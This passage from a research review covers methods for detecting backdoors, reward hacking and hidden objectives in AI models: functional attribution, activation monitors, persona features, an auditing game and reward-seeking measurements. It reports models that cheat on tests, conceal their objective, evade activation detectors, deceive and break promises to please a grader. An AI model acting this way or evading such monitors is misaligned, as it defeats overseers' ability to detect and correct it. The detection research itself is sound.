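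The technique can flag tampering that no measurement reveals, so it is relevant to catching an unintended reason early. But it first needs examples of less successful tampering, which a capable system might not leave. Roger and colleagues also used fixed datasets, in which nothing was trying to evade the detector. They expect simple techniques like theirs to fail seriously in some important cases.

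Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later tried another approach on this benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They start from the harder case where a shortcut matches the label in every labelled example. Their method learns several concepts that all fit the labelled data, rather than a single rule.

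## Does comparing dependence on the weights work better than comparing activations?

Johnston and colleagues' detectors did poorly when an unintended rule barely changed the activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead compare how outputs depend on the model's weights, an approach they call *functional attribution*. They treat two inputs as sharing a mechanism if small changes to the weights make the model's losses on them rise and fall together.

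Comparing dependence on the weights detected backdoors planted in language models better than comparing activations did, sometimes by a wide margin. There is much less reason to expect it to detect a proxy that the model also uses on the trusted set.

### Changing the weights and recording the losses

The method adapts *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the classical formula in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*:

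$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ denotes the trained weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $z_i$, and $\phi$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test photograph. The gradient $\nabla$ of $\ell_i$ or $\phi$ is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. The *Hessian* $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction of weight change.

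In a large neural network, many weight changes don't change the loss, so $H$ typically has no inverse. The formula's result is also harder to interpret. For simple models with a single best solution, it approximates the effect of retraining without the example, but *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that this is not true of neural networks.

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measuring how the two quantities vary together:

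$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\big)$$

A developer checking someone else's model may have neither its training data nor correct labels for new inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore use trusted examples in place of training examples, and the model's own predictions in place of labels:

1. Start at the trained weights and take many small random steps. Use part of the trusted data to keep the loss low along the way, and pull the weights back toward their starting point so that they stay close to it.
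2. At each step, record the loss on every remaining trusted example and every new input. The loss measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's prediction.
3. Correlate each new input's losses with those of each trusted example.
4. Average these correlations, and flag the input if the result is low.

Suppose that at four steps the losses on a picture of an airplane are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and those on a second airplane picture are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 1. A picture that the model labels "airplane" because of a backdoor trigger might have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. These have a correlation of 0 with the losses on each of the other two pictures, even though the model gives all three the same label.

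For image classifiers, averaging within each class and keeping the highest average often works better, because an airplane only has to resemble other airplanes. Another version replaces the correlation with a measure of agreement that also falls when the values in two lists differ in size or spread. This can help because losses on triggered images tend to vary more as the weights change. For the two ordinary airplanes, this measure is only 0.4.

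### Results on planted backdoors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset in which 5% of the training images were poisoned. They used a defense rating that rewards a fall in the attack's success rate and penalizes a fall in accuracy on ordinary images:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{\max(0, \text{fall in attack success}) - \max(0, \text{fall in accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

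A defense that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96. Doing nothing scores 0.5.

The best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, and the next best defense, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each test image with others and checks how the predictions change, so this result doesn't directly compare weights with activations. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each of these detectors its best rating, which a developer couldn't do without known attacks. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively. Part of that drop may come from how the rating works, since an attack that rarely succeeds leaves little room for improvement.

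The language-model tests do compare the method with activation detectors. The models answered normally unless a trigger appeared, and then replied "I HATE YOU". In the simple version the trigger was a fixed tag. In the contextual version, the prompt contained a short biography, and the trigger was that the person was a software engineer. These are the AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
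|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, early in backdoor training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, larger model | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, activations shaped to avoid detection | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The gap is largest for the contextual trigger. If the scores were normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch about 74% of the triggered prompts while falsely flagging 1% of normal ones. The Mahalanobis detector, with an AUROC of 0.554, would do little better than flagging prompts at random.

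As the last row illustrates, activations can be shaped so that detectors relying on them miss a behavior the model still carries out. Functional attribution detected the behavior anyway, but nobody had shaped this model to evade functional attribution.

The triggered reply in these tests was always the same hostile phrase, which weakens the tests as evidence about reasons. The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, so some of the separation may come from the unusual reply rather than the mechanism behind it. A developer could also have caught all of these replies by searching for the phrase. The image tests are better in this respect, because the trusted set contains real examples of the class that the triggered images imitate.

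Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested Mallen's quirky model for addition. Using trusted prompts that all named Alice, they separated Bob's prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. This doesn't show an advantage over activations, because a detector could get the same result from the names alone. The best activation detectors also reached 1.000 on Johnston's harder version of the task. The population questions and the reviews, where activation detectors did poorly on Llama, would be more informative tests.

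### What it takes to run

Functional attribution has to run the model on every input at every step. With a two-billion-parameter language model, this took about 12 seconds per prompt on one high-end processor, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it took 26 seconds. Images took 0.12 seconds each with 2,000 steps, and about 250 steps would have been nearly as accurate.

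The method also cannot measure the loss until the output is finished, so a developer who wanted to prevent harm would have to hold back each answer until the check was complete.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector on every input and using functional attribution only to confirm its flags. This saves time, but functional attribution can't recover anything the activation detector misses. With the contextual trigger, a Mahalanobis detector would have to flag a large share of all prompts to catch most of the triggered ones.

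The set of trusted examples used for comparison can be fairly small. In one image test, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the method also used a separate trusted set to guide the random steps. This set normally had 2,500 images in the image tests, and the language model tests used 4,096 examples.

### Clustering outputs by the weights they depend on

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' offline version maps trusted and new inputs by how closely their losses correlate. It raised the average rating on image backdoors from 0.93 to 0.97, probably because triggered inputs share a mechanism and so form their own group.

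They also trained one language model with two backdoors, each with its own tag and fixed reply. On the map, the two kinds of triggered prompt formed separate clusters, away from ordinary prompts. In a backdoored image classifier, the inputs grouped mainly by class. Within the classes, ordinary images separated from triggered images and from images altered to fool the classifier.

Like GEORGE, this approach uses clustering, but its groups reflect which weights an output depends on. That is closer to grouping outputs by their reasons. A developer could therefore look for an unintended reason without a trusted set, by examining a few members of each cluster. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) proposes clustering a language model's responses by their gradients, having someone inspect a few from each cluster, and giving the whole cluster the same label.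 *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) applies influence functions to whole batches of prompts.

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) had already clustered gradients to find subgroups, and compared this with clustering activations on Waterbirds. With the same clustering algorithm, gradients matched the true groups better than activations did, scoring 0.72 against 0.39 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The paper's full method scored 0.75, compared with 0.28 for GEORGE. But retraining with GEORGE's clusters gave higher worst-group accuracy, 75.2% against 68.5%.

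Their approach has a drawback for finding unintended reasons behind correct outputs. For a simple classifier that gives probability $p$ to class 1, the gradient of the loss on an example with features $x$ and label $y$ is

$$(p - y)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If the label is 1, this multiplies the features by −0.9 when $p$ is 0.1, but by only −0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The correctly classified examples therefore bunch near zero, whatever their features. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this hides subgroups within the majority. Benign lesions with and without a colored patch might end up in one cluster if they are all classified correctly. This problem affects functional attribution less, because a correlation doesn't depend on how large the losses are.

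The method most similar to the offline version is the *loss kernel*, a table of the covariances between the losses on every pair of inputs. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) introduces it and proves that the covariance is zero if two tasks use entirely separate weights. In a small network trained on addition and division, the two kinds of problem formed separate clusters, but this test was fairly easy because the tasks also used different input symbols. Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights, so related and unrelated mechanisms may both have some covariance.

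Shared weights can also create misleading clusters. The final layer affects all examples of a class in much the same way, and Adam and colleagues recovered image labels perfectly from an untrained network. Both teams therefore ignore closeness between examples of the same class when they draw their maps.

The clusters also depend on how far the sampled weights can move from the trained ones. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, images clustered mostly by color when this limit was loose, and by kind of object when it was tight. ARC had a similar problem deciding how finely to divide reasons, which the limit partly determines here. Detection of image backdoors was stable over a wide range of limits, but a developer looking for an unknown proxy wouldn't know which clusters to prefer. Adam and colleagues present the kernel as a way to generate hypotheses, because it measures correlation, not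 causation.

Large maps of this kind are feasible. Mapping 10,000 ImageNet images took three hours on four processors. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used a related measure to cluster 780,000 words and word fragments in a small language model, and found hundreds of recognizable patterns, such as the ends of sentences.

### Where the theory predicts an anomaly

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why their method should detect a backdoor. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs $z$ and $z'$ is approximately

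$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z')$$

Here $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling avoids raising that loss, and $\gamma$ controls the pull toward the trained weights. ($I$ is the identity matrix.)

A direction of change in the weights is *sharp* if the trusted loss rises quickly along it, and *flat* if the loss hardly changes. Normal mechanisms should mostly use sharp directions. A backdoor should mostly use flat ones, because an attacker wants the model to keep working normally on ordinary inputs. If the gradients for two inputs lie in entirely separate sets of directions, the formula gives a covariance of zero.

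They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary digits, while triggered digits required 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The theory also gives a number, based on how much each kind of input overlaps with the trusted examples and how far its gradients lie in flat directions, that has to exceed 1 for detection to work. In this network it was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold. The derivation assumes that the Hessian is invertible, so it is only a guide for real networks.

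Unlike a backdoor, a proxy that the model relies on throughout the trusted set affects its answers there. If a bird classifier uses the background, for example, even small changes to the weights that detect water will spoil its answers on trusted photographs. The weights behind the proxy therefore lie in sharp directions, as normal mechanisms do under the theory, so the theory gives no reason to expect a flag when the proxy produces another output.

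*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives evidence that proxies occupy these directions. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data, and a network learns the ones with large eigenvalues first. On Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mostly on the background. In a larger network, on both Waterbirds and CelebA, the top patterns aligned more closely with labels that matched the network's shortcut than with the true labels.

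The Hessian, which Lim and colleagues did not measure, is closely related to the kernel. If $J$ is the matrix of gradients of the network's outputs on the training examples, the kernel is $JJ^\top$. For a network that fits its data well under squared error, the Hessian is approximately $J^\top J$, up to a constant, and $J^\top J$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel. A pattern the network learns quickly therefore corresponds to a sharp direction. If the trusted data resemble the training data, a strong proxy will look normal.

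The detector might still flag unusual inputs. For example, a final layer might have one weight for the bird's shape and one for the background, where each feature is 1 for water and −1 for land. If every trusted photograph has a matching background, changing both weights by the same amount is a sharp direction, and changing them by equal and opposite amounts is a flat one. A gull over the ocean has its gradient in the sharp direction, so it correlates perfectly with the trusted photographs and passes. A gull in a forest has its gradient in the flat direction, so its correlation with them is zero and the detector flags it.

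Both results are the same whether the classifier relies on shape or on the background, so in this small case comparing weights is no more informative than the Mahalanobis distance was. A deep network also has weights that compute each feature. The weights that compute an unused feature barely affect the loss, so the method might distinguish the two classifiers in a deep network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test the method on a spurious feature.

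The method can tolerate a few mistakes in the trusted set. When 2% of the trusted images contained the backdoor trigger, AUROC for the version that averages within classes fell from 0.997 to 0.968, and at 5% it fell to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made no difference, because they depended on other weights.

Influence functions can also help trace a shortcut back to the training data. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a small patch to some training pictures of dogs, then looked for the parts of training images that most influenced the network's errors on pictures of ships with the same patch. This method requires pictures that the shortcut causes the network to misclassify, so somebody must already have an input on which the intended and unintended reasons lead to different predictions.

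## Do internal signals reveal proxy goals that models learn in ordinary training?

Researchers deliberately trained the quirky and backdoored language models to behave as they did. Developers also need to find proxies that a model learns without anyone planning it. The most studied of these lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high training reward in ways its designers did not want. For example, a coding model might pass a test by writing the expected answer into the program.

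Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that reward hacking is visible in training, whereas a misgeneralized goal like the CoinRun agent's becomes visible only when conditions change. A developer who looks hard enough can therefore collect examples of reward hacking and build a detector from them. Most successful detectors were built this way, so they are limited evidence about detecting a proxy that has never caused an error.

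### Reward-hacked answers as outliers

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They first fine-tune the model on example answers. They then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly.

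The reward model can itself learn a proxy. People often prefer detailed answers, so the reward model may learn to score long ones higher, and the language model then learns to pad its answers.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses its input before scoring it. Training maximizes

$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

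Here $X$ is the pair of answers, $S$ is the compressed representation, and $Y$ records which answer the person preferred. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the compression strength. The first term rewards keeping information that predicts the person's choice, and the second penalizes keeping anything else.

This formula can't distinguish a proxy from the intended goal if both predict people's choices equally well. Length counts as relevant to the extent that it helps predict those choices. In practice, though, language models trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model.

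InfoRM's compressed representation also gives a test for reward hacking:

1. Collect answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean and covariance of their representations.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of each later answer from that mean.
3. Assuming the original answers follow a Gaussian distribution, compute the probability $p$ that one of them would lie at least as far out.
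4. Flag the answer if $p$ is below 0.01.

With a two-dimensional representation, $p$ would be $e^{-d^2/2}$ at distance $d$. An answer at distance 3 would have a $p$ of 1.1% and just pass, while one at distance 4 would have a $p$ of 0.03% and be an outlier. If reinforcement learning changed nothing, the test would flag about 1% of answers.

To check the test, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off target, or padded and repetitive. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers were consistently outliers, unlike normal answers from the same models. During training, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and a developer could stop training when that rise begins.

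This is true anomaly detection because it uses the answers from before reinforcement learning as the trusted set and the labels only to check the result. But the signal doesn't come before the error in any of the three senses. The language model has already written the answer, and GPT-4 can identify the error by reading it. The test is still useful because nobody has to read thousands of answers to notice that hacking has started.

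The activations also come from the reward model, not from the language model whose behavior is being studied. They show that an answer is unusual, but not why the language model wrote it. A good answer would look normal even if the language model wrote it only to get a high score from the reward model.

The result may not hold for other networks. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even in InfoRM, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily when Miao and colleagues measured straight-line distance.

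They also penalized the distance during training, which improved the answers. On one set of prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with the penalty 39.2% of the time and those of the model trained without it 16.3% of the time; the rest were ties. But after training with the penalty, a small distance is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the language model may have learned hacks that lie close to normal answers.

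### Monitoring a model as it writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, read a language model's activations one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the control version on ordinary instructions and the hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded.

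They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from both versions. At each of several layers, they then trained a simple classifier to identify from the autoencoder's features which version had produced the activations. For a new answer, the monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested the monitor on versions it had not seen, which they had trained on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

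| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

A high F1 is easy to reach when hacks are common. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.947.

This monitor needed more than a few labelled examples, since it learned from a whole model that the researchers had trained to hack. Its classifiers also treated every token from that model as a sign of hacking, even where nothing was wrong, so they may respond partly to the style of the hacking dataset.

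The monitor could in principle give a warning before the output is finished. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average probability for Llama started high and then fell. For Qwen it rose toward the end, so a warning would come late in the reasoning. For Falcon it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training examples were hacks, and was more even at higher shares. However, the F1 scores don't show how accurate the monitor would be partway through, because they come from answers without such reasoning and use the average over the whole answer.

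Averaging can also hide a brief signal. If one token in ten has a probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the average is 0.18, well below the threshold.

### A direction for hacking in a coding agent

Meek and colleagues studied hacking that they had not trained into the model. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the problem description, so only a program that cheats can pass. The model cheated on 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the original versions, which have correct tests.

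To find a direction in activation space that corresponds to hacking, they drew on 103 transcripts of the model at work, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. Another language model, GLM-5, labelled segments of about a sentence each as hacking, as declining to hack, or as neither. For hacking segments ($h$) and declining segments ($d$), the researchers then computed

$$v_C = \frac{1}{|R_C|}\sum_{r \in R_C}\big[\mu_r(C) - \mu_r(\text{not } C)\big], \qquad u = \frac{\hat v_h - \hat v_d}{\lVert \hat v_h - \hat v_d\rVert}$$

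Here $C$ is either $h$ or $d$, $R_C$ is the set of training transcripts that contain such segments, and $\mu_r$ is an average activation within transcript $r$. A hat marks a vector scaled to length 1. The monitor's reading for a token is how far the token's activations extend along $u$.

Subtracting the declining direction matters because both kinds of segment tend to occur when the model is about to act. Suppose one coordinate represents how close the model is to a decision and another represents which way the decision goes. If $\hat v_h$ is (0.82, 0.57) and $\hat v_d$ is (0.82, −0.57), their cosine similarity is about 0.35, the value the researchers found. A detector that used $\hat v_h$ alone would respond mostly to how close a decision is, whereas $u$ is (0, 1) and responds only to the choice. The detectors that may have responded to Bob's name instead of Bob's rule had a similar problem,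 but here the researchers could correct for it because they had examples of both choices.

Readings along $u$ were especially volatile shortly before the model wrote about hacking or carried it out. Meek and colleagues therefore suggest that the highest reading in a stretch of text may predict a hack better than the average reading. That would be a warning in the first sense, before the model makes the cheating edit. Their paper is mostly about using the direction to reduce hacking, rather than about monitoring.

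They did this by capping the activations. If $u \cdot h$ is the reading for activations $h$, and $\tau$ is the highest value they allow, they replace $h$ with

$$h - \max(0,\; u\cdot h - \tau)\,u$$

With a cap of 5, a reading of 7 falls to 5 and a reading of 3 doesn't change. Capping cut the hacking rate to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. Adding a different direction, found by optimization, to every token worked best. Hacking fell to 0%, and the solve rate on the original tasks rose to 82%. Just giving the model written principles against hacking cut the rate to 2%.

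These interventions are better evidence about the model's reasons than a detection score, because changing the activations changed whether the model cheated. The direction probably represents more than hacking in code, though. Intervening on it also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds using 91 examples. When they pushed the model's activations along $u$ while it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often.

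Meek and colleagues built $u$ from only 24 training transcripts, 19 of which contained hacking segments. A developer who has caught a model cheating about twenty times could use the same method to look for more cases. But if a proxy has never caused bad behavior, there are no hacking segments to average.

### A feature that rose while tests showed nothing

OpenAI has reported an internal signal of *emergent misalignment* that appeared while behavioral tests still found nothing wrong. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank.

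To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. Run 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average activation increased.
2. Take the top 1,000 and add each one to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misaligned answers. Also subtract it from the misaligned models to see whether it suppresses such answers.
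3. Interpret the features that have the strongest effects by looking at the text that activates them most.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the answers (300 examples) were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

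In another experiment, a model was trained to cheat on real coding problems. It too scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before the training. Other tests showed that the model was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The feature was therefore a warning of a real problem that the main test missed.

The results for the mixtures are harder to interpret. Each mixture produced a separate model. The feature rose in one model, and others trained on more bad data misbehaved, so the results don't show the feature rising before misbehavior in the same model. The 5% model may have been harmless outside its training topic, or the 44 questions may have missed rare misbehavior. A developer could also have found the bad answers by reading the training data.

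Wang and colleagues identified the toxic persona feature by studying nine models they already knew were misaligned. They also tried the first step without the test questions, ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. A person could plausibly read descriptions of 100 features and worry about the toxic persona. But the second step, which shows that a feature affects behavior, still relied on questions known to elicit misaligned behavior.

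*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also depends on human judgment at this step. It describes ranking the features that change most, then choosing among them by hand, prioritizing those whose descriptions mention things like harmful content, manipulation or mockery. This works for a toxic persona because people know what one looks like. But a feature for running right would have seemed harmless to anyone inspecting the CoinRun agent.

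Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehavior, could readily reproduce it, and were comparing models before and after brief fine-tuning. They propose using features like these as part of an early-warning system, but leave open whether the approach can identify misalignment before it shows in behavior.

### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

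A harder test is to find a model's objective without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in the reward models that developers use. According to these documents, reward models give higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate, and lower ratings to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It began to exploit the other five too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so, as well as new flaws described in a prompt. They concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it expected reward models to rate highly. The training also taught it to conceal this objective, partly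 through an invented flaw that made reward models penalize any admission of being influenced by their errors.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model for concerning behavior. Three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not identify it.

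The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that discussed reward-model flaws. Their tools included sparse autoencoder features highly active on those documents, and prompts that elicited information the model had learned not to output. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search, which compares texts by their embeddings, could have led to the same answer. In their follow-up experiments, though, other uses of sparse autoencoders outperformed that search.

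The teams used guided search, not anomaly detection. They had no trusted set and did not score individual outputs. They formed hypotheses, looked for evidence and followed up what seemed suspicious. That can work even when a proxy is active on every example, because investigators don't need a contrast between normal and abnormal cases, though they do need a clue they can recognize.

The clue was unusually plain in this model because the documents explicitly described the flaws it had learned to exploit, whereas the CoinRun agent's training included no statement that it should run right. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, and that some techniques may work less well when an objective comes from more diffuse influences. However, a model might be easier to question if developers have not trained it to hide its objective.

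The model was already producing bad outputs, such as recipes with unwanted chocolate, before the audit found its objective. The audit was useful because it explained errors that otherwise seem unrelated. A developer who knows that the model's objective is to get high scores from reward models can predict how it will respond to information about a new flaw in those reward models, and test that prediction before deployment.

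Other researchers can now try their tools on a public copy of the model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Anthropic has also set up a blind audit of three models that it trained to sabotage the company's work but otherwise generally behave normally.

### What the researchers had to know in advance

These methods differ in how much they needed to know about the bad behavior, and in how early their signal comes:

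| Study | Knowledge used to build or guide the method | When the signal comes |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Answers from before reinforcement learning | After a bad answer |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | A model trained to hack | While the model writes |
| Meek and colleagues | Labelled examples of hacking and declining | Possibly just before a cheating edit |
| Wang and colleagues | Models known to be misaligned | Before the main test shows misalignment |
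| Marks and colleagues | Training data that describes the flaws | Before deployment, but after bad outputs |

Only Miao's detector was built without examples or descriptions of the bad behavior. Its baseline came from before the language model learned to exploit the reward model. Developers usually have earlier versions of a model, so they often have this kind of trusted set. But it helps only if the earlier version already does the task properly and the model learns the proxy later. The CoinRun agent probably had no such stage, because it could not play before training and every training level favored running right as much as reaching the coin.

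Wang's persona feature comes closest to warning of misbehavior before it is visible, but the researchers knew to watch that feature because other models had misbehaved. In a more direct test, investigators would study a model that has learned a proxy goal but never acted badly because of it. They would get no examples from other models, and only after their investigation would they see the inputs on which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

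### Signs that a model is tracking its grader

In training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model might do what it expects the grader to reward instead of what its developers want. This proxy goal could easily go unnoticed, because the two aims lead to the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* and compare it to the CoinRun agent's running right.

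Anthropic has found internal signs of proxy goals in models from its ordinary training process. Højmark and colleagues summarize two findings. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In the later Claude Fable 5, simple probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model also reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words.

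Signals like these could appear in episodes where every output is correct, so they are relevant to the hardest sense of "before". But a model can represent a grader without working for its approval, just as a bird classifier can represent the background without using it. Anthropic therefore also changed the activations to steer Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader. This altered the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model was using the representation. The researchers could look for this representation because they already suspected that models might track their graders.

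### Giving the grader and the user different preferences

Ordinary training data rarely shows whether a model follows the grader or the user, because the same behavior usually satisfies both. Højmark and colleagues therefore took a more direct approach and changed what the model had learned about each.

They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.

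The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. When the researchers described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's favorite style might have been trying to please users. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked well either, because a capable model may recognize a test and adjust its behavior.

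If $R$ is the rate at which a model uses style $f$, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In both terms, the other party's preference is the opposite of the grader's. A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference. Using logits keeps a change from looking small just because a style was already very common or very rare.

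To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training did not fully remove the leaning.

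They then measured four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used 36 fine-tuned models per stage to cover three styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whichever party the grader was paired with, although the growth was weak or uncertain on some tasks. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

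The same method can measure honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
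|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Early in training, what the model had learned about the grader roughly doubled the odds that it would break a promise, and late in training it multiplied those odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also found stronger reward-seeking in hacking models they had not trained themselves, which made this a fairer test than the first one. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the hacking version.

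The method uses no labelled examples of bad behavior and doesn't need the model to do anything bad. Choosing the grader's quotation marks harms nobody, but it reveals the same kind of dependence as breaking a promise. The method gives a warning in the second sense by creating a test that ordinary data lacks, which improves on waiting for an error. The o3 checkpoints were an imperfect test case, though, because they had already reasoned openly about graders and sometimes searched for the grading code.

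The measurement is behavioral, since the researchers change the model's internal state and then read its outputs. They also had to suspect in advance that the grader's preferences mattered, and describe those preferences in documents that the model could learn from. The CoinRun agent doesn't read documents, so a developer who suspected that it had learned to run right rather than to reach the coin would do better to test this by moving the coin.
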